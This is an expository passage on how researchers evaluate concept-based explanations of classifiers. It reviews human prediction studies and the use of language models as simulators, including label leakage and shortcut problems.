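People can agree with a model in this way without predicting anything. A clinician who sees "malignant" on the screen and diagnoses keratosis knows the model's output but disagrees with it. A beginner who copies every suggested move always agrees with the model, but might not be able to predict any of its moves without the suggestions. The Blackjack models learned from a published strategy guide, and the more accurate one followed it 98.9% of the time. Someone who knew the guide could predict that model almost perfectly without seeing any concepts, and still choose to play differently.

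The clinicians' results show how agreement can rise for other reasons. The model was right about 70% of the photographs, and the clinicians were right in 78% of their diagnoses. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have agreed with it in

0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.22 = 0.61,

or 61% of cases. They agreed with its first label in 77.5%. Perhaps the model persuaded them, or perhaps the same photographs were hard for both. Neither would mean that the clinicians could predict the model.

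The sliders complicate the measure further, because overall agreement includes matches with labels the model gave after a participant changed its concepts. When Blackjack players used the sliders, they agreed with the model's first suggestion 76.7% of the time, but overall agreement was 86.7%. Some may have moved the sliders until the model suggested the move they wanted.

Concepts may still have helped people play. With the more accurate model, players who saw concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, against 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestions. This result is useful, but it doesn't measure whether players could predict the label. The same setup could test that if the researchers hid the label and asked players what it would be, or how it would change if "plaque" were absent. The sliders would give the correct answer to the second question.

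### The earlier studies that Furby and colleagues cite

Furby and colleagues write that concept explanations had underperformed at finding biases and predicting models, and cite two studies from 2022. Neither study is good evidence that concepts fail to help people predict a classifier.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked participants which features mattered to a classifier, but not to predict its outputs. The classifier distinguished two invented animals, each made of eight blocks, mainly by the position of their legs, but also by their colour and, to a lesser extent, the shape of the blocks. Participants rated five features as relevant or irrelevant while looking at the explanation. The 59 people who saw concepts were right 32% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The 71 who saw only a grid of images, sorted by the classifier's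 score, were right 81% of the time.

The concepts appeared as highlighted regions in example images. This works badly for features that occupy the same place, such as an animal's colour and shape. One participant complained that every image had at least the whole animal highlighted. Only 19% of the concept group correctly said the background was irrelevant.

Sixt and colleagues built their images to challenge existing methods and predicted that concepts would do worse than the grid. The method also suited the network poorly. The network's activations included negative numbers, so the researchers had to drop the rule that concepts can only add together, and even the five concepts they chose correlated only weakly with the output. The result is a serious reason for caution about highlighted regions, but it doesn't show how well clearer concepts would work.

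The other study is an odd one to cite against concepts. In *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022) propose a classifier that gives a weight to each feature and to combinations of features. The features can be human-defined concepts, so an explanation might include one weight for "snow" and another for "snow and trees together". Dubey and colleagues report that people found their models more interpretable than explanations added to a black-box network after training. That comparison concerns how a model combines its features, so a better result for their classifier need not count against concepts.

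### Applying an explanation and learning from it

Suppose someone swaps the names on the husky display, so that it reads "fur +3, snow −1". The total is still +2, so participants who can see the display while predicting will still answer "wolf" and score just as well. But participants who study the swapped displays and then predict without them will look for fur in the new photographs and do badly.

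A gain with visible explanations therefore shows that people can work out the output from the display. If the display includes the contributions, the gain does not show that the classifier uses the named concepts or that participants paid attention to the names. The evidence is somewhat stronger when people have to find the concepts in the image, as in the scene experiment, because they must at least understand what the names refer to. However, they can still look up the weights each time, so they do not need to remember which concepts matter.

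When explanations are hidden during testing, a gain shows that people learned something from the training examples that also worked on new ones. It does not show that they could follow a long, detailed explanation of a single output, which nobody could be expected to memorise. Similarly, a failure does not show that an explanation is unreadable. If participants in the fox task had seen each concept's contribution to both foxes' scores for every test photograph, they might have predicted almost every output but learned nothing they could use on a new photograph shown without an explanation.

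Which ability matters depends on what someone wants to do. A clinician who sees an explanation normally sees the output too, and does not need to infer one from the other. Being able to read the explanation may help the clinician judge whether to accept the output. Someone deciding whether to use the husky classifier in a snowy country has to predict outputs it has not produced yet. Better predictions with the explanations visible are very little evidence that people can do that.

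## Language models as meta-predictors

Human studies that compare concept explanations need dozens of participants for each method and task, so it is impractical to repeat them for every display, classifier and setting that might change the outcome. Some researchers have therefore used a simulator LLM as the meta-predictor, a large language model that predicts the classifier's outputs from the examples and explanations in its prompt.

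Antonin Poché and colleagues did this on a large scale with text classifiers in *ConSim*. They ran 24,560 experimental settings (23,360 according to their appendix) with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for about $7. In each setting, GPT-4o-mini made 20 predictions, about as many as each participant in the husky experiment made for $1.40. Hiring one person per setting at that rate would have cost about $34,000.

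A simulator also keeps no memory between prompts, so the same model can be tested in every condition without practice effects. Colin and colleagues put each person in only one condition to avoid these effects.

### What the simulator reads

The experiment adapts the human protocol and has three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task and a list of the classes. It may also get a global explanation.
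2. In the learning phase, it reads 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with a local explanation of each output.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, without explanations.

The classifier is right about half of the 40 texts and wrong about the other half.

One of the prompts in *ConSim* concerns a classifier that sorts short biographies into ten occupations. The prompt's global explanation starts with a numbered list of concepts, each shown as the five words that activate it most. Concept 12 is "dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth", and concept 14 is "patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india". A second list gives the important concepts for each occupation, and concepts 12 and 14 both count towards "dentist".

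Explanations should convey patterns like concept 14. The classifier seems to use Indian names and places as evidence that someone is a dentist, which people would be unlikely to guess from knowing what dentists do. A simulator that used this concept might correctly predict that the classifier will mistake an Indian physician for a dentist.

The prompt gives each concept's importance as one of four marks, from two minus signs to two plus signs. A single plus sign means the concept accounts for 5% to 30% of the total importance for that class. In preliminary tests, these marks worked better than numbers or words such as "high". Unlike CRAFT's Sobol indices, the marks also show which class a concept counts towards.

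Poché's team extracted one set of concepts for all the classes together, whereas CRAFT extracts concepts for one class at a time. A concept that favours two classes therefore appears on both lists, as concept 1 does for "surgeon" and "physician". This overlap, which participants in the fox task were not shown, lets the simulator infer that the concept does little to separate the two classes.

To find out which parts of the prompt matter, the researchers tested a global explanation alone, a global explanation with the learning examples, and both of these with local explanations. Each version had a matching baseline without explanations.

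The prompt opens with "You are a classifier. For each sample, you have to predict the class." It does not mention imitating another model. A simulator following this prompt could reasonably predict each person's real occupation instead of the classifier's output, and GPT-4o-mini is good at predicting occupations.

To address this risk, Poché's team also ran every prompt with anonymised class names, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". A simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography still has to work out which label the classifier uses for surgeons. The team expected this to make the simulator rely on the explanations.

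### Ranking methods by pairwise wins

Accuracy on ten occupations can't be compared with accuracy on positive and negative film reviews, so the researchers compared methods only within the same setting. They treated each setting as a vote. If one method's explanations led to 12 correct predictions and another's led to 10, the first method got two points and the second got none. If they tied, each got one point.

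For each pair of methods, they added up the points and counted one as beating the other if it got at least half. The method that beat the most others ranked first. This is Copeland's method of counting votes in an election.

The ranking does not depend on the size of the wins. A method that beats another in 51% of settings, by one answer each time, ranks above it, just as it would if it won every setting by ten answers. The researchers therefore also reported average differences in accuracy and tested them for significance.

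They compared five concept extraction methods on two sets of film reviews, a set of tweets labelled by emotion, and the biographies:

- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) is the technique that CRAFT uses.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild the classifier's activations from a few features at a time.
- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions in the activations that vary independently.
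- Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) pack as much information as possible into the fewest directions.

A further condition skipped concept extraction and treated each neuron as a concept. The table gives the ranks with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator.

| Explanation | Biographies | IMDB reviews | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Tweets | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
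| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| ICA | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Single neurons | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| None | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| PCA | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| SVD | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

NMF came first on every dataset, while PCA and SVD did worse overall than giving no explanation. Two of the five researchers had an interest in NMF doing well, because Agustin Picard had worked on CRAFT, and he and Fanny Jourdan had worked on Cockatiel, a similar method. The researchers could apply NMF only to two classifiers that they had modified to avoid negative activations.

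NMF also came first in a partial repeat of the experiment with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5. Single neurons came second or third with all three simulators. This raises doubts about how much concept extraction helps, because using single neurons requires no extraction.

The simplest way of describing a concept, showing its five most activating words, also worked better than using a label chosen from a list that a more capable language model had proposed.

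Local explanations did not seem to help once the simulator had a global one. But people in the husky task did about ten points better when CRAFT's heatmaps showed them where each concept was. This may be because it is harder for a person to find a concept in a photograph than for a language model to find dental words in a biography.

Methods tended to rank higher when they represented the classifier's activations more faithfully and lower when their sets of concepts were more complex. Colin and colleagues had found no such link with faithfulness when people studied heatmaps. The properties that make an explanation useful may differ between simulators and people, or perhaps faithfulness varies more among these concept methods than it did among the heatmap methods.

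The most important result is that Poché's team detected no gain from any kind of explanation when the simulator could see the class names. The clear gains came with the anonymised prompts. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini ignored the concepts whenever it could take a shortcut.

They did not check the ranking against human participants, and acknowledge that "there is no actual proof that the ranking would be similar" with people. Agreement among the three simulators is only weak evidence that it would be, because language models may all take the same shortcuts.

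### Solving the task instead of predicting the classifier

In September 2026, Poché and a mostly new team published a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, that casts doubt on his earlier method. They used six text datasets and four simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 50 sets of examples for each task and pooled them in groups of five, so each score came from 100 predictions instead of 20.

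The ranking was broadly the same as before, except that the sparse autoencoder now came first. Sparse autoencoders, ICA and a variant of NMF did better than giving no explanation, and PCA and SVD stayed near the bottom.

The team then tested simulators with only the task description and class names, without any examples of the classifier's outputs. The simulators still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They had no information about the particular classifier, so their predictions could only be their own classifications of the text.

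That score is higher than it may look, because the classifier was wrong about half of the texts and knowing every true label would earn only 0.5. Let *p* be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and *q* the share of its errors that the simulator matches. The score is

½ × *p* + ½ × *q*.

To score 0.7, the simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors (*q* = 0.4), even if it matches every correct output (*p* = 1). If it misses any correct outputs, *q* must be higher. For example, if *p* is 0.9, *q* must be 0.5.

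The likely reason is that the simulator and the classifier make some of the same mistakes, as the baseline group and the classifier probably did in the fox task. For example, if a surgeon's biography mentions only a hospital and a medical degree, both the classifier and the simulator may answer "physician".

On the IMDB film reviews, the simulators seemed to label the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Given the task description and class names, each gave the true label more than 90% of the time. They matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews, whatever else the prompt included.

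Adding examples and explanations changed few answers. Across all datasets, any two prompt versions led to the same answer 77% to 90% of the time. For three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally raised scores by only one to three points. Heatmap-style weights on individual words helped only Qwen significantly, and explanations written in ordinary sentences helped none of the simulators.

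The simulators may have used the explanations even though the gains were small. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, the first concept the sparse autoencoder showed for "dentist" was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". SVD's first concept was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", marked as evidence against that class. The average score was 71.2% with each method. The replication treats this as a sign of the shortcut, but a careful reader might have scored the same, since anyone would already assume that the classifier associates dentists with teeth.

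Scores generally fell when the team tried the obvious remedy of instructing the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output even when its own answer differed. Perhaps the instruction led simulators to predict errors without helping them identify which ones the classifier would make.

### When an explanation reveals the hidden labels

Anonymised class names prevent this shortcut but allow another. To expose it, the replication introduced a deliberately empty explanation called classes-as-concepts, in which every concept is the name of a class. This explanation amounts to "the concept for surgeon is surgeon" when the class names are real, but anonymising them turns it into "the concept for Class_0 is surgeon", which reveals the hidden name and lets the simulator go back to classifying the biographies itself.

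This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real concept method when the names were anonymised. The table gives its average lead with Qwen as the simulator.

| Classes-as-concepts compared with | Real class names | Anonymised class names |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.2 points (not significant) | 13.8 points |
| Sparse autoencoder | behind | 2.2 points |

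When the names were hidden, the sparse autoencoder therefore scored almost 12 points higher than no explanation. Its explanations could have produced all of that gain by revealing the labels.

It is hard to learn what the labels mean from the examples alone because the classifier is wrong about half of them. If it puts half of the surgeons in the learning phase in another class, a simulator cannot easily tell that Class_0 means "surgeon". An explanation that makes this clear is valuable even if it contains no other information.

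The biography prompt in *ConSim* has the same weakness. For nine of its ten occupations, the five words listed for an important concept include the occupation's name. Replacing "nurse" with a number hides little if the concept beside the number is "nurses, nurse, nursing, emergency, obstetrics". According to the replication, removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because "tooth" and "dental" would identify the dentists just as well.

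This makes the original ranking hard to interpret. The methods differed most on the anonymised prompts, where a method can do well by producing concepts that resemble the classes. PCA and SVD may have ranked low partly because their concepts resemble the classes less. But leakage probably doesn't explain the whole ranking. In the replication, the sparse autoencoder also led the other concept methods when class names were visible, winning 60% to 66% of comparisons, though its average lead was less than two points.

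### Harder tasks and better tests

Explanations helped most clearly on GoEmotions, a collection of short comments labelled by emotion. The team picked labels that are easy to confuse, such as "anger", "annoyance" and "neutral". The classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was only 0.541 over the full set of labels. The simulators' scores without explanations were also lower on this dataset. A description of how the classifier separates anger from annoyance can be more useful to a simulator that can't confidently separate them itself.

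Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. Every kind of explanation lowered its average score, and every drop was significant except the one for global concept explanations without examples. Llama also matched the classifiers less often overall, so it may not have been capable enough to use the longer prompts. If the team had used only this simulator, they would have concluded that explanations make predictions worse.

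The replication ends with advice for future experiments:

- Test simulators mostly on the classifier's errors.
- Include classes-as-concepts or a similar test for leakage.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report each one's results separately.
- Draw enough sets of examples for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model cannot easily solve from what it already knows.

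The first recommendation needs care when there are only two classes. If the classifier misclassifies 80% of the film reviews, a simulator that detects this can score about 80% by reversing its own labels, again without learning what the classifier responds to.

All four simulators were small by the standards of 2026, with at most 15 billion parameters, and the team ran them without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation. But it would also be better at solving the underlying task directly, so it could be more likely to take that shortcut.

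### Do simulators agree with people?

Poché's team argued in 2025 that simulators could stand in for people. They relied mainly on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated one human experiment with seven language models. In the original experiment, people studied an app's decisions about whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. One group saw causal explanations, which gave the reasons for a decision, and another saw counterfactual explanations, which described what would have changed it. Everyone rated the explanations, predicted the app's output for 16 new cases without explanations, and said how confident they were.

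For each of the three measures, the original experiment tested the effect of explanation type, the effect of familiarity, and their interaction, which gave nine statistical results. The best two models matched six of the nine. Agreement was highest on the prediction task and lowest on confidence.

Matching six of nine results is weak support. If a model had a 50% chance of matching each result, it would match six or more about a quarter of the time, and the best of seven such models would usually do so. The real chance of matching each result by luck may be lower, because a match required both the right direction and the right significance. The study also involved no concept explanations, and Bombassei De Bona and colleagues warn that the original experiment may have been in the models' training data.

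In a larger test, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) compared 14 newer models with people in five published studies. It measured how closely each model's ranking of the explanations matched people's. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

A teaching task, again about blood alcohol, was the closest of the five to forward simulation. People who had studied counterfactual explanations later got 63.6% of predictions right, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for a control group. Kenny and colleagues suspected that the models had already learned the formula for blood alcohol, so they built an artificial dataset with unnamed features and an invented rule. Eight of the 14 models ranked the three conditions in the same order as the human results, and 13 correlated positively with those results.

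Three conditions can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match the human order one time in six and correlate positively with it half the time. The 14 models did much better than chance, though models from the same company are not independent. The human order is also uncertain, because adjacent conditions differ by only about two points.

Kenny and colleagues also explain when a simulator will get an order right even if its scores are wrong. Write *μ*ᵢ for people's average score with explanation *i*, and *ε*ᵢ for the simulator's error in estimating it. The simulator is sure to put explanations *i* and *j* in the right order if

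|*ε*ᵢ − *ε*ⱼ| < |*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ|.

Suppose people score 85% with one explanation and 75% with another. A simulator that scores 93% and 87% is too high on both, but by similar amounts (8 and 12 points), so it still ranks the explanations correctly. If it scores 87% and 90%, it is too high by 2 and 15 points and ranks them in the wrong order.

This is a problem for ranking similar concept methods. If people's scores with two methods differ by only two points, the simulator's errors on those methods must differ by less than two points to guarantee the right order. The ranking would be much safer with a gap like the 14 points between concepts-only CRAFT and ACE on the huskies.

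Text classification was a particular problem in this study too. On a set of biographies related to the one in *ConSim*, the models were already so accurate without explanations that explanations could add little, and Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main results. They advise extra caution with text classification and recommend simulators as a complement to human studies.

Agreement between people and simulators looks weaker when both answer the same questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested explanations that GPT-4 wrote for its own yes-or-no answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question, first without the explanation and then with it. Two language models did the same task.

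The weaker model, GPT-3.5, made the same prediction as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, when guessing would give about 50%. The stronger model, GPT-4.1, was no closer to human judgement. Judging by the breakdown by question type, it agreed with people 57% of the time in both rounds.

People and language models differed even more in how much they benefited from explanations. People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Across all the explanations in the study, including those written by two other models, the average gain was about 15 points for GPT-4.1 and 31 for GPT-3.5.

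Much of that difference comes from the scoring. People had to answer every question, while the language models could leave questions unanswered, which Hong and Roth counted as wrong answers. In one condition, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 35.8% to 65.9%, mainly because it attempted 77% of the questions with explanations and only 44% without them. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.4%.

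Research outside explainability supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used an experiment on how credibility warnings affect people's ratings of political headlines. It found that language models could reproduce the presence and direction of an effect, but could not reliably reproduce its size. A Utility score measures the size of an effect, so a simulator's score is a poor estimate of the score people would get.

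Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. When they made small wording changes that greatly altered a question's meaning, people's and models' answers diverged, even for CENTAUR, a model trained on responses from psychology experiments. They recommend checking language models against human responses for every new application.

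None of these studies made that check for concept explanations, which would require giving people and simulators the same concepts for the same classifier. The husky experiment would be a natural place to start, because some language models can now take images as input and the human scores already exist. A simulator would have to reproduce the large gap between CRAFT and ACE in the first study and CRAFT's failure with the boxes in the second. Researchers would also need to test a new shortcut, because a language model's training data very likely includes descriptions of the classifier that relied on snow to identify wolves.
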